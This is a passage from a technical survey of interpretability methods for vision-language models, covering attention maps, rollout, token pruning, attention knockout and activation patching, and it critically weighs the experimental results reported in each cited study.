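where A is the averaged attention matrix and I is the identity matrix, in which every token keeps only its own content. Finally, rollout multiplies the adjusted matrices of all the layers together.

In layer 1 of a two-layer model, for example, the table's token might give a weight of 0.6 to the cup and 0.4 to itself, while the last token attends only to itself. In layer 2, the last token gives 0.8 to the table and 0.2 to itself, so a map from that layer shows no weight on the cup. Rollout's adjustment halves the weights between different tokens, to 0.3 from table to cup and 0.4 from last token to table. Rollout then gives the cup 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 and the table 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28, where 0.7 is the table's adjusted weight on its own content.

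Rollout assumes that tokens' contents mix linearly in proportion to the attention weights, as the survey *Understanding Video Transformers for Segmentation* (2023) explains. It ignores the value vectors and the feed-forward networks, so a sink token with a large weight and a tiny value vector still counts in full. It also assumes an equal split between old and new content, although the real proportions differ between tokens and layers. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026), a mathematical study of the method, cautions that its results describe propagation through attention and not how the hidden states change.

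Rollout also doesn't depend on the model's answer, so if the last token could lead to either "cup" or "table", both words would get the same map. *AtMan* (2023) adapted rollout to a model that generates text and found large artifacts at the last two image patches, perhaps because of the mask.

### Weighting attention by its effect on the answer

*Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2021) presented a method that does depend on the answer. The method computes the gradient of the answer's score with respect to every attention weight, multiplies each weight by its gradient, sets negative products to zero and averages over the heads. It then carries the result through the layers much as rollout does, adding each layer's contribution to a running total.

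Suppose that the value vectors of patches A and B both point towards the answer and that the head's output feeds directly into the answer's score. The gradients of the score with respect to the attention weights are then 0.01 for A and 2 for B. Multiplying them by the weights, 0.7 and 0.1, gives 0.007 and 0.2, so the method accounts for the values. It also removes regions that count against the answer, which can't be identified from a vector's length alone.

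Multiplying attention weights by their gradients assumes that the effect of a tiny change in a weight predicts the effect of removing the connection entirely. This can fail when another patch would make up for the loss. Setting negative products to zero before averaging can also hide the fact that two heads cancel each other out. If one head contributes +0.2 from a patch and another contributes −0.2, the average is 0.1, although their net effect is zero. Even so, these gradient-weighted maps did much better than raw attention in the deletion tests on Qwen3-VL-4B.

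Token activation maps, which also appeared in those tests, use the image tokens' hidden states instead of attention weights. *Token Activation Map to Visually Explain Multimodal LLMs* (2025) proposed them and included a step to remove redundant activation, because otherwise words such as "with" and even a full stop produce bright maps.

The paper calls this step "estimated causal inference", but the step adjusts the map without intervening in the model. The paper also evaluates the maps partly by how closely they match human understanding, which is evidence that they are plausible. The method assumes that if an image token's state matches a word, the model used that token to produce the word. This can't be literally true when the state comes from the last layer, because no later layer can use it. The model may have used the same information in earlier layers, which would explain why these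 maps can still highlight regions that matter.

### Does keeping the most attended tokens beat keeping random ones?

Research on making VLMs faster provides another test of whether attention identifies the image tokens that matter. Processing hundreds of image tokens takes a lot of compute, so *An Image is Worth 1/2 Tokens After Layer 2* (2024) proposed FastV, which ranks them by the attention they receive early in the language model and deletes the lowest. If the ranking is good, the model should perform better with the remaining tokens than with the same number chosen at random.

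Wen, Gao and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Token Pruning in Multimodal Large Language Models*, using LLaVA-1.5-7B, which has 576 image tokens. The table shows how much of the original performance remained, averaged over eight benchmarks.

| Image tokens kept | 144 tokens | 64 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 95.0% | 89.1% |
| Most attended (FastV) | 89.8% | 78.2% |
| Most attended in each part of the sequence | 93.2% | 87.2% |
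| Least attended | 70.8% | 61.8% |

Keeping the most attended tokens gave worse results than keeping random ones, but keeping the least attended was much worse than either. The ranking therefore contains information about which tokens matter, although some of the difference may come from position, since the least attended tokens tend to be near the top of the image. Wen and colleagues attribute FastV's result to its preference for tokens near the bottom. Selecting a fixed number of tokens from each part of the sequence closed most of the gap with random selection.

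The result also depends on the task. On TextVQA, FastV beat random selection by 53.6 to 51.7 with 144 tokens, which is consistent with attention's better results on that benchmark in deletion tests. With 64 tokens, FastV was slightly behind. When the task was to draw a box around a named object, FastV preserved 18.8% of the original performance and random selection preserved 23.2%, although one might expect attention to help most on this task.

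Zhao and colleagues corrected the position bias and the attention to padding in FastV. With 128 tokens, this raised FastV's average score on ten benchmarks from 59.6 to 62.5, close to the unpruned model's 63.1, and its POPE score from 72.0 to 83.1. They did not test random tokens, but Wen and colleagues' random selection scored 79.4 on POPE with 144 tokens. FastV scored almost the same on POPE in both papers, so the comparison is reasonable, and it suggests that corrected attention can beat random selection.

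Wu and colleagues report that in the first seven layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B, most pruning methods, including those based on attention, kept more information than random selection did. The gap narrowed after layer 10, and from layer 14 random selection did better than every method tested. They measured the information in each token alone and added up the results, which may explain why their early-layer result seems to conflict with the table. Ten tokens that show the same part of a dog may each be informative yet together contain little more information than one of them. A random set is more likely to include the rest of the scene. Methods that chose tokens for their diversity also kept more information than those based on attention.

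The best layer for ranking image tokens remains unclear. *When Text Matters* (2026) finds that text tokens' attention to the image is less informative in early layers, and its method makes the final selection in the middle of the language model. On TextVQA, FastV's score with 128 tokens rose from 56.9 to 58.0 when Zhao and colleagues pruned at layer 16 instead of layer 2. The gain doesn't show that the later ranking was better, because by layer 16 the model has already used many of the image tokens.

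Attention inside the image encoder has a similar weakness. *LearnPruner* (2026) ranked patches by the attention they received from the encoder's summary token, and found that randomly chosen foreground patches did about as well. Much of the ranking's benefit may therefore come from separating foreground from background, which does little to identify the patches relevant to the question.

*RI-Prune* (2026) reports that, when the input contained several images, the tokens FastV kept contributed only slightly more to the correct answer than random tokens did. The paper attributes this to redundancy among the selected tokens. Its own method, which accounts for the relations between tokens, did better.

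## What happens when a model is prevented from attending to the image?

Wu and colleagues could delete every image token halfway through the layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B with little loss of performance on a broad benchmark. By that depth, other tokens must have held the visual information the model still needed. Attention knockout can help identify those tokens by blocking one group at a time from attending to the image.

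### From the image to the question to the answer

Two studies from late 2024 set the pattern for this work. In the first, Zhang and colleagues tested four LLaVA models and reported mainly on LLaVA-1.5-13B, which has 40 layers. They used six types of question from GQA, averaging about 920 questions per type. A typical question asks whether a door is made of wood or metal. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly and blocked attention in nine neighboring layers at a time.

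| Blocked attention | Where the effect was largest | Change in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| From the question to the image | Layers 0 to 4 | About −60% on average |
| From the question to the image | Around layer 10 | About −21% on average for four question types, less for the other two |
| From the last token to the question | Middle layers | As much as −30% for questions like the one about the door |
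| From the last token to the image | No clear peak | Close to zero for most question types |
| From the last token to itself | No clear peak | Close to zero |

These results suggest that visual information moves from the image to the question tokens in the lower layers, and from the question tokens to the last token in the middle layers. The last token's attention to the image mattered slightly for open questions, such as which part of the picture a dog is in. But when attention is blocked in only nine layers, the last token can still attend to the image in the other 31, so this experiment alone can't rule out that it gets visual information directly from the image.

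To see whether the two separate drops in the first two rows of the table differ, Zhang and colleagues divided the image into patches that contained the objects in the question and all the other patches. Blocking the other patches caused most of the first drop, and blocking the object patches caused most of the second. They conclude that the question tokens first receive general information about the scene and then details of the relevant objects. The second half of this conclusion is better supported. The other patches could have had a larger effect in the first drop simply because there were more of them, but that can't explain why the object patches had a larger effect in the second.

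They also applied the logit lens, passing the last token's hidden state at each layer through the model's output layer to see which word the model would have produced at that point. In the middle layers, the probability of the correct answer rose from near zero to between 20% and 70%, depending on the question type. The most probable word at first began with a lowercase letter, which later layers capitalized. An attention map from the last layer, which some researchers prefer, therefore shows where the last token attends when the content of the answer is largely settled.

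### Descriptions written without direct access to the image

In *What's in the Image?*, Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024) studied longer answers from a much larger model, InternVL2-76B. They gave it 80 photographs from COCO with the prompt "describe the image". More than 60% of the attention from the description's words went to the prompt's text tokens, which made up less than 5% of all tokens. This at first seems odd, because the prompt is the same for every photograph.

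To find out what the prompt tokens contributed, Kaduri and colleagues blocked the generated words from attending to the image in every layer. Visual information could then reach the description only through the prompt. A second language model listed the objects in the descriptions generated with and without the block, and an F1 score measured how well the two lists matched. Even when blocking attention had almost no effect, the score was only about 0.8, mainly because it is often unclear what counts as an object, so 0.8 is the practical maximum.

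Without direct access to the image, the model still scored 0.4. Its descriptions kept the main subject but lost or distorted details. For a photograph of pigeons around a bagel, it mentioned a pigeon but left out the bagel and a plastic spoon, and claimed the pigeon was defecating. It described a Marine's white cap as black. The prompt tokens had evidently stored a rough summary of each picture.

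The opposite knockout stopped the prompt tokens from attending to the image but let the generated words attend to all of it. The score fell to zero. The model apologized that it had no access to visual content, or kept repeating "I'm sorry". Kaduri and colleagues take this to confirm that the summary in the prompt tokens is essential. The apologies make me doubt that the zero measures how much information was missing. The generated words still had access to the whole image, and the block may have put the model in a state that training had not prepared it for. The score of 0.4 is more informative, because it comes from coherent descriptions.

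They also blocked attention to the image everywhere except in layers 20 to 40, about a quarter of the network. Scores stayed between 0.75 and 0.81, even when the block applied to both the prompt and the generated words. This seems inconsistent with the result for LLaVA-1.5-13B, where blocking the lowest layers did the most damage. The models differ in size and training, and a list of objects is a cruder measure than the probability of a single word, so it isn't clear which difference is responsible.

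Kaduri and colleagues also compared the knockout results with attention maps. They picked out objects that disappeared from the descriptions when the generated words could not attend to the image, then examined the maps for the words that named those objects in the unedited runs. In the middle layers, the brightest point lay on the object or within about one patch of it in nearly 73% of cases. This is encouraging for maps of individual words in a description, because the model needed direct access to the image to mention these objects. But the knockout blocked the whole image, so it did not test whether the patches under the brightest point supplied the information needed to name the object.

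In another test, they kept only the prompt tokens and the image tokens that had received the most attention during the description, then asked the model new yes/no questions from MME, where guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| What the model could use | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The whole image, processed afresh for each question | 84.8% |
| Prompt tokens and the top 5% of image tokens | 81.5% |
| Prompt tokens and the top 2% | 77.2% |
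| The top 2% only | 62.4% |
| Prompt tokens only | 61.0% |

So the summary and the selected patches contain different information, and the model needs both. But the comparison didn't include random selection of image tokens, which did well in the pruning experiments, so these figures can't show that attention chose the right 5%.

### When one token carries the picture

The result of a knockout can depend on a token that doesn't belong to any patch. *The Narrow Gate* (Serra, Ortu and colleagues, 2024) compared LLaVA-OneVision-7B, which is built on an existing language model, with Chameleon-7B and Emu3, which learned from images and text together from the start and can generate both. In all three, a special token marks the end of the image. Serra and colleagues stopped the text from attending to this token in one run, and to any of the image tokens before it in another. They used 2,000 examples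 for each of the two captioning tasks and for VQA v2. In the ImageNet task, the model had to name an animal.

| Model | Blocked from the text | VQA v2 | COCO captions | Flickr captions | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon-7B | Nothing | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| | End-of-image token | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| | All image tokens | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| Emu3 | Nothing | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
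| | End-of-image token | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| | All image tokens | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | Nothing | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| | End-of-image token | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| | All image tokens | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

In Chameleon, blocking only the end-of-image token did more damage on every task than blocking the entire image. The animal-naming score didn't fall when the image tokens were blocked, so everything needed for that task had already reached the end-of-image token. LLaVA showed the opposite pattern. Its score of 0.00 on VQA v2 is suspicious, because that dataset contains many yes/no questions and a model that guessed would get some of them right. The block probably disrupted LLaVA's output as well as removing visual information.

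The evidence from Emu3 is weaker than the paper suggests. Serra and colleagues say that blocking the end-of-image token lowered scores by roughly 50% across tasks, but the drop was only about 16% on VQA v2 and 31% on ImageNet. Blocking the image tokens lowered Emu3's VQA v2 score more than blocking the end-of-image token did.

A patching experiment supports the main finding. Serra and colleagues took the end-of-image token's hidden state from a run on a photograph of one animal and inserted it into a run on a photograph of another. Chameleon then rated the first animal as more likely than the second in about 90% of cases, and Emu3 did so in about 75%. The patch had no measurable effect in LLaVA.

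An attention map of Chameleon would be badly misleading. In the middle and later layers, the last image token received 66% to 86% of the attention from the text to the image tokens and the end-of-image token combined, but its hidden states contained almost no information about what the picture showed. Serra and colleagues checked whether images with similar hidden states at a given token belonged to the same ImageNet class. The overlap was near zero for the last image token and above 0.4 for the end-of-image token. The map would therefore be brightest at a position with little content, and it would omit the end-of-image token, which mattered most but doesn't correspond to any part of the picture.

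Serra and colleagues think training produces this bottleneck by keeping images and text apart inside the model. In Chameleon, the hidden states of image and text tokens stayed nearly unrelated through all layers, with a similarity below 0.1. In LLaVA, the similarity rose to 0.5 in the late layers. *From Vision to Language* (Testa, Wong and colleagues, 2026) cites a related finding by Neo and colleagues, that visual representations can become more like text as they pass through the layers. The bottleneck isn't permanent, because the model almost recovered its normal performance when Serra and colleagues trained it further with the end-of-image token hidden.

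### Questions about videos

With videos, the model also has to compare frames. Kim and colleagues trained LLaVA-NeXT-7B further on videos and gave it eight frames per clip. When they stopped image tokens from attending to earlier frames in the first half of the layers, accuracy fell by 18 to 61 percentage points on questions that the model had answered correctly. In one example, the model now answered that a sphere moved to the left when it had moved to the right. A map of the text's attention to the frames would not show this attention between frames.

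They then tested whether the text route was sufficient. They blocked the last token from attending to the video in every layer, and allowed only three kinds of exchange, each in the layers where it had seemed to matter: between frames, from the video to the question, and from the question to the last token. This left 42% of the original attention connections. Accuracy on TVBench, a test of reasoning about time, fell only from 51.5% to 51.2%, whereas blocking the same number of connections at random reduced it to 40.1%. Kim and colleagues had used TVBench questions to choose the layers, so a second benchmark, TOMATO, is a fairer test. Accuracy on TOMATO fell from 30.2% to 29.2%, compared with 23.1% for random blocking. Results were similar for three other models. This is stronger evidence than a single harmless knockout, because all the visual information had to take the text route and the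 model still performed about as well as before.

These were multiple-choice questions, and the last token got most of its information from the tokens of the correct option. Testa and colleagues found something similar in September 2026 with Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-OneVision-7B. The models had to choose between two Italian descriptions of a video that differed in one detail, such as whether a girl walks on a carpet or a path. Testa and colleagues inserted each description as the model's response and compared the model's probabilities for the two. They applied each block in all layers, so the concern about a nine-layer window doesn't apply.

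Stopping the response from attending to the video changed accuracy by no more than 1.4 points. Stopping the prompt, which contained both descriptions, from attending to the video lowered accuracy by 10.6 to 15.5 points on questions about space and causes. That left the models within about four points of their accuracy with no video, even though the response tokens could still attend to every frame, so most of the video's benefit had come through the prompt. The results for questions about the order of events were harder to interpret because, with this way of scoring, the models did worse than chance even with the video, partly because they were biased against certain wordings, such as sentences with "while".

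### Direct and step-by-step answers

A model that reasons in writing can write down what it sees in an image and use those words later. Osaka and colleagues studied how this changes the model's need for the image, mainly in Qwen2.5-VL-32B, which has 64 layers. In their simplest task, the model counted the shapes of one color in a picture of six or seven colored shapes. They also used 100 photographs from TallyQA, with questions such as how many laptops are in the picture. The model either gave only the answer or first reasoned step by step in up to 120 words.

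For direct answers, blocking the question tokens from attending to the image lowered accuracy, even though the answer tokens could still attend to it. Accuracy fell if the block began before about layer 44 for the colored shapes, or before about layer 24 for the photographs. Blocking the answer tokens, or the markers that introduce the answer, caused no measurable loss, whichever layer the block began at.

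Step-by-step answers lost accuracy when the model was blocked from attending to the image while writing them, even though the question tokens had attended to it normally. The loss was smaller when the block started later. For the colored shapes, a block starting after 32 answer tokens caused about two thirds as much loss as one starting after the first token, and a block starting after 64 tokens caused little loss. For the photographs, the loss had already faded when the block started after 32 tokens.

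The instruction to reason was not enough to create this dependence. When Osaka and colleagues kept the instruction but forced the model to start with its final answer, the loss disappeared. They don't claim that reasoning itself is the cause, since step-by-step answers also involve more text and computation. On the photographs, answering step by step made the model more dependent on the image without making the unedited model more accurate. With the image blocked, its step-by-step answers were less accurate than its direct answers had been.

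Questions about the colors of objects in GQA photographs didn't fit this pattern. Step-by-step answers to them lost little accuracy as long as the question tokens could attend to the image. Osaka and colleagues saw a clear loss only when they blocked the question tokens from attending to it as well.

They then supplied a text list of every shape's color, size and position. This removed the loss on the counting task, although the list didn't state the count. The same list without the colors did not remove it, and neither did unrelated text of the same length. Text can therefore replace access to the image if it contains what the question requires.

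Correct text in the conversation doesn't make up for a blocked image if it leaves out what the next question requires. In a second task, the model was first asked which quarter of a picture contained the only red triangle, and then how many blue objects were in that quarter. The correct answer to the first question, "lower right", doesn't give the colors of the other two objects there. With this reply in the conversation, blocking the image lowered accuracy on the second question. When the reply also listed the objects as a blue square, a red triangle and a red square, the drop in accuracy was close to zero. A reply of equal length that gave only the shapes did not help.

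### The same words, but a different need for the image

A model carries forward the hidden states of earlier tokens as well as their text, and those states may contain visual information that the text doesn't express. Osaka and colleagues designed an experiment to separate the effects of the text from those of the hidden states. They took the first 64 tokens of step-by-step answers to the question about the blue objects and fed them back to the model word for word in two runs. The answer tokens could attend to the image in both runs, but the question tokens could attend to it in only one. From token 65 onward, the researchers either blocked the model's access to the image or did not intervene.

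They did this with opening words from two sets of runs, one where the question tokens could attend to the image and one where they could not.

| Question's access when the model first wrote the opening | Question's access during the replay | Accuracy without the later block | Accuracy with it | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 87% | 81% | 6 |
| Yes | No | 80% | 66% | 14 |
| No | Yes | 83% | 67% | 16 |
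| No | No | 69% | 33% | 36 |

For the first set of openings, the later block caused a drop that was 8 points larger when the question tokens had been unable to attend to the image (95% confidence interval 1 to 15). For the second set, the drop was 20 points larger (95% confidence interval 9 to 31). The visible words were identical within each comparison, so the hidden states must have differed in a way that affected how much the model still depended on the image.

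The last row exaggerates the gradual loss of information. Its 33% accuracy is what a model would get by giving the same answer every time, since the three possible counts were about equally common. Much of the loss came from one recurring mistake, because in 43 of the 67 errors the model stated that the object from the first question was the only one in that quarter. Osaka and colleagues also point out that the model wrote freely after token 64, so they can't say which hidden states made the difference.

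### Before and after the model writes the colors

If attention to the image is blocked after a fixed number of tokens, one answer may already list the colors while another is still introducing the task. Osaka and colleagues therefore chose a separate point for each answer. The "before" block began just as the model was about to write the first color of an object other than the one it already knew about. The "after" block began once the text gave both missing colors, or listed the objects completely enough to determine the right count.

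When the question tokens had normal access to the image, the block before the colors lowered accuracy by 16.7 points and the block after them lowered it by 0.0 points. When the question tokens had no access, the losses were 29.0 and 1.4 points. These figures include every answer that reached the relevant stage, so the two blocks were tested on slightly different sets of answers, but the gap between the two losses remained when Osaka and colleagues compared the same images.

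The key-value swap with a recolored picture made the model more likely to give that picture's count, but only when the swap happened before the model wrote the colors. So at that earlier stage the answer still depended on what the image showed, and the loss from the knockout wasn't merely a reaction to blocked attention.

The change has two plausible explanations. The model may take the colors from its own text once it has written them, or it may settle on a count at about the same time, without needing the colors it writes. The experiments can't distinguish between them. The "after" stage also comes later in the answer, and Osaka and colleagues identified the stages with a rule that relied on the known colors in each picture. They developed the rule on the same images and did not independently check its labels.

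Some of the findings also held in InternVL3-14B. On the colored shapes, its direct answers depended on the question tokens' access to the image, and its step-by-step answers lost accuracy when the model lost access to the image while writing. A reply that stated the colors also protected accuracy. But blocking the question tokens from the image increased the later loss of accuracy only at the very beginning of the answer. The results from the replay, the two stages and the swap come only from Qwen2.5-VL-32B.

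### Which token's attention should a map show?

Suppose someone asks a model what color a cup is, and it answers "red". In layer 10, the question token "cup" attends to a patch of the red cup, and in layer 20, the last token attends to "cup". A map of the last token's attention to the image doesn't show the step where color information moved from the image to the token "cup". It may highlight the table or an attention sink instead, while a map of the attention from "cup" in layer 10 would highlight the right patch.

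The knockouts support Kang and colleagues' view that information collects in the last token. For short answers, though, much of the visual information seems to arrive through the question or answer-option tokens, and the last token's attention to the image is a poor record of where those tokens got it. Sadanandan and Behzadan also used the last text token in their patch test on chest X-rays. Their result still counts against last-token maps, but a map of the question tokens' attention might have done better. Attention rollout includes indirect routes through text tokens, which may be one reason it did well in Ky and colleagues' comparison.

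When a model answers step by step, the attention map for the final number may be taken too late. If the model has already written "a blue square", the map from when it produced the word "blue" is more useful. In a free description, the words that name objects are reasonable places to start, because Kaduri and colleagues' maps lined up with details that required direct access to the image.

This advice holds only if the knockouts found the route that the model normally uses, and Salazar and colleagues' patching experiments suggest that some models use the text route only when the direct one is blocked. Taking the map from the question tokens also makes it harder to choose a map, because every question token has its own set of maps and may collect visual information that the answer never uses. To test one of these maps, a researcher could block its token from attending to the highlighted patches,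 in the layers the map came from, and compare the effect with a matched control. Zhang and colleagues ran a similar experiment with object patches, but they chose the patches using boxes that people had drawn, not the model's attention.

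## Does a knockout reveal the route the model normally uses?

Suppose a model's last token normally gets the color of a cup directly from the image tokens, but the question token "cup" also holds a copy of it. When a researcher blocks the last token from attending to the image, the model still answers "red" by using the copy. The model normally uses the blocked connection, but the unchanged answer makes it seem unimportant.

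Salazar and colleagues designed their experiments to distinguish the route a model uses from the routes it could use. The last token can get visual information straight from the image tokens (the direct route) or from question tokens that have already collected it (the text route). The main experiments used Qwen3-VL-4B.

### Setting the text against the image

The model had to identify an object (recognition), say where one object was in relation to another (spatial relations), and say where an object was in the picture (localization). Each task used 400 synthetic pictures of colored shapes, as well as photographs.

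The synthetic image pairs used for patching differ only in the relevant feature. For example, a circle might become a star of the same color in the same place. For recognition in photographs, the researchers paired two pictures that fit the same question, such as "What is the person holding?" For the two spatial tasks, they flipped the photograph.

They then ran the model on one image and replaced the question tokens' hidden states, in every layer, with those from the run on the other image. Suppose a dog is left of a cat in the original and right of it in the flipped version. When the model runs on the original with the replaced states, the image tokens support "left" and the question tokens support "right". The model's answer shows which set of tokens had more influence on it. Because the replacement covers every layer, the question tokens can't pick up "left" from the image again.

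The table shows how often the answer followed the question tokens. In all other cases it followed the image.

| Task | Synthetic images | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | 0.0% of 200 pairs | 3.3% of 61 pairs |
| Spatial relations | 98.0% of 200 pairs | 91.4% of 959 pairs |
| Localization | 0.0% of 200 pairs | 89.9% of 1,770 pairs |

Qwen3-VL-4B relied mainly on the direct route to name an object and on the text route to compare two positions. Patching one layer at a time led to the same conclusion. When the model named an object, patching the image tokens changed the answer even in late layers, while patching the question tokens had no effect at any layer. When it compared positions, patching affected the answer at the image tokens in early layers, the question tokens in middle layers and the last token in the final layers.

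Localization took the direct route for shapes and the text route for photographs. Salazar and colleagues suggest that photographs contain other objects, so the model may have to find the right object before it can give its position. Scene complexity may not be the whole reason, though, because the possible answers also differ. The flipped photographs only test left against right, whereas a shape could also be at the top or bottom.

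### Blocking a route that the model was using

Salazar and colleagues also applied knockouts to the same model, in all layers at once. These are the changes in accuracy, in percentage points:

| Task | Images | Last token can't attend to the image | Question can't attend to the image | Last token can't attend to the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Synthetic | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Recognition | Photographs | +1.4 | −2.7 | +2.1 |
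| Spatial relations | Synthetic | 0.0 | −10.5 | 0.0 |
| Spatial relations | Photographs | −1.5 | −34.9 | −1.5 |
| Localization | Synthetic | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Localization | Photographs | +3.6 | −18.3 | −1.6 |

Patching had shown that the model uses the direct route for recognition and for synthetic localization, yet blocking that route did not reduce accuracy in any of these cases. Someone who saw only the knockout results might conclude that the last token never takes information from the image, and dismiss every map of its attention.

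The model could answer without the direct route because the question tokens held a usable copy of the information. Given a noise image and question tokens from a run on the real image, the model picked the right answer in every synthetic case. On photographs, it was right in 94.9% of cases for spatial relations, 95.8% for localization and 81.9% for recognition. In recognition, however, those question tokens had almost no influence when an intact image contradicted them.

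The argument that the model fell back on the text route is incomplete, because Salazar and colleagues neither blocked nor patched the fixed template tokens that chat models place around the question. They mention the template as a possible reason why the last column is close to zero even for spatial relations, where the question tokens had decided the answer. A template token after the question could also bypass the knockout of the direct route by carrying information from the image to the last token. The published knockouts close one connection at a time. Closing the direct route and the text route together would show whether the fallback depends on the question tokens.

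Text-only models can also compensate for lost components, though Salazar and colleagues note that earlier studies found only partial compensation. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) studied eight attention heads in GPT-2 small known to act as backups for three others. Ranking heads by the effect of disabling each one alone placed the backups barely above ordinary heads, with an AUC of 0.60, where 0.5 is chance. Ranking them by how much their importance grew after the three primary heads were disabled raised the AUC to 0.94.

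Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, doubt that such backups switch on in response to damage. They weakened the main signal by different amounts in four language models that judged statements true or false. Of 81 downstream components, 68 responded roughly in proportion to the weakening, and 52 of those had a built-in tendency to counteract the signal. Removing the signal also removes that opposition, so the damage looks smaller than the signal's real contribution. The VLM result is similar in that the question tokens already contained their copy before anything was blocked.

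### What a drop in accuracy adds

If accuracy collapses after a knockout, the model had no adequate substitute for the blocked connection while the edit was in place. A collapse is more informative than unchanged accuracy, but it doesn't prove that the missing information normally passed through that connection.

The patching and knockout results for LLaVA-1.5-7B seem to conflict. According to the patching results, the model also used the direct route for recognition. But when the question tokens could not attend to the image, its accuracy on synthetic shapes fell from 100% to 24.5%, the same as with no image, even though the last token could still attend to every patch. Blocking the direct route lowered accuracy by only 0.5 points.

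Patching may have missed a dependence on the question tokens, or those tokens may need some access to the image before the last token can use the image properly. The result fits poorly with a clean division between the two routes, and Salazar and colleagues don't explain it.

### Why earlier studies disagreed

Using knockouts in LLaVA, Zhang and colleagues found evidence of the text route for every type of question they tried. Neo and colleagues had also used knockouts, but concluded that the information used to identify objects passes directly from the image to the last token. Salazar and colleagues argue that the two studies used different tasks and that one model can contain both routes.

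The same argument applies to two later studies. *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models* (2026) found that the words for objects carry information about where those objects are, which fits the text route. In that study, the model had to compare two positions, such as whether a dog is to the left or right of a cat. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) found signs that the last token retrieves an object's color from the image. Salazar and colleagues count this as recognition because the model has to name an attribute, even though the question identifies the object by its position.

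Listing the answer options in the prompt can also change the route. When the recognition prompt ended with "Answer only with" and a list of shapes, patching the question tokens began to change many answers, so the model was using the text route. Accuracy on the synthetic shapes was 100% with or without the list, so difficulty doesn't explain the change. Listing the options didn't change the main route for the other two tasks, and rewording the question didn't change it for any of the three.

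This probably explains part of Zhang and colleagues' result, because many of their questions named the possible answers, such as wood or metal. They saw a slight effect of the direct route on open questions. The video studies that found visual information passing through the prompt also used prompts that contained the answer options.

Neo and colleagues saw performance drop when the last token could not attend to the image, but Salazar and colleagues saw almost no drop on a similar recognition task, with questions taken from Neo and colleagues' study. Both groups still agree that models identify objects by the direct route, in which the last token attends to the image.

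### Other models and sizes

The main pattern held in the larger 8B and 32B versions of Qwen3-VL. The answer never followed the question tokens in recognition, and it followed them about 99% of the time for spatial relations in photographs. For synthetic relations, the 8B model's answer followed them only 79.5% of the time.

InternVL3.5-4B showed the same division between tasks, though patching the text had somewhat weaker effects. LLaVA-1.5-7B, however, used the text route for localization even with synthetic shapes. It answered only 28.5% of the synthetic questions about spatial relations correctly, compared with 24.8% without an image, so it is a poor model for studying that task.

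Salazar and colleagues limit their conclusions to three tasks and single-token answers. The routes stayed the same when they repeated the patching after supplying the start of a sentence, such as "The dog is located at the". But they did not test captions or multi-step reasoning, and they worked with whole groups of tokens, so the results don't identify the attention heads that carry the information.

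### Can patching mislead too?

A contest between image and text shows which one wins when they disagree. In an ordinary run they agree, and both may contribute.

The restoration score can miss a contribution that is too small to change the model's answer. Suppose there are two possible answers, and the original one leads by 10 logits, while the other image would give its own answer a lead of 10. Patching the question tokens reduces the original answer's lead from 10 to 4, a shift of 6 of the 20 logits that separate the two runs. But the probability of the other answer rises only from 0.00005 to 0.018, so the restoration score is about 0.02. The near-zero scores in recognition are therefore good evidence that the image dominated, but they don't show that the question tokens contributed nothing.

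A patch can also change the answer in a way the researcher isn't measuring. Cui and colleagues showed Qwen2-VL-7B rows of three colored squares and replaced the last token's activations with those from a run with a different picture and question. Patching before layer 20 had no effect. In layers 20 to 22, the answer changed to the color of the square in the original picture that had the same position as the correct square in the other picture. From layer 23, the answer became the color of the correct square in the other picture.

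At the last token, the model apparently first represented something like "the third square" and then retrieved its color. A researcher who counted only answers from the other picture would have recorded the patch at layers 20 to 22 as a failure, even though it changed the answer in a precise and informative way.

Replacing the whole image is also hard in some models. *What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?* (2026) points out that Qwen3-VL adds more image-encoder features inside its first three layers. Unlike in LLaVA, patching the image tokens before the first layer therefore isn't equivalent to changing the picture. Results for the earliest layers of Qwen3-VL may understate the image's role, though this doesn't affect the test that patches the question tokens in every layer.

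Patching into a damaged run carries the same risk as a knockout. Palit and colleagues brought this method, called causal tracing, from text models to BLIP, an early vision-language model, in 2023, and Basu and colleagues applied it to LLaVA in 2024. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) still uses it, adding enough noise to the image tokens to reduce accuracy to chance and then restoring one component at a time. The paper treats a large recovery as a sign that the component is critical for carrying visual information. But the noise leaves no competing image, so a component that normally serves only as a backup could look critical.

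Cui and colleagues report a related effect. The language model has its own representation of the order of objects, which plays a minor part unless the position information from the image encoder is degraded or missing.

### A null result that was almost guaranteed

*Encoded but Disconnected* (Zhang, 2026; a different Zhang from the LLaVA knockout study) used patching to argue that VLMs often contain the right answer without using it. The study examined wrong answers to POPE's yes/no questions about objects, applying the logit lens to the last token. The correct answer was the most probable word in at least one middle layer in 74.5% of errors in LLaVA-1.5-7B, 91.0% in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 68.5% in InternVL3-8B.

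These percentages may not show that the models had detected the object. The correct answer appeared in the middle layers in at least 95% of the cases where a model wrongly said "no", but in fewer than 5% of those where it wrongly said "yes". These layers would produce the same pattern if they favored "yes" whatever the picture showed.

Zhang tested whether the middle layers affected the answer by patching in hidden states from questions that the model had answered correctly. A patch succeeded if it changed the wrong answer to the right one. Patching any one layer and token succeeded for 0 of 50 pairs in LLaVA, 0 of 44 in Qwen and at most 1 of 50 in InternVL3. Zhang concludes that the signal in the middle layers doesn't cause the final answer.

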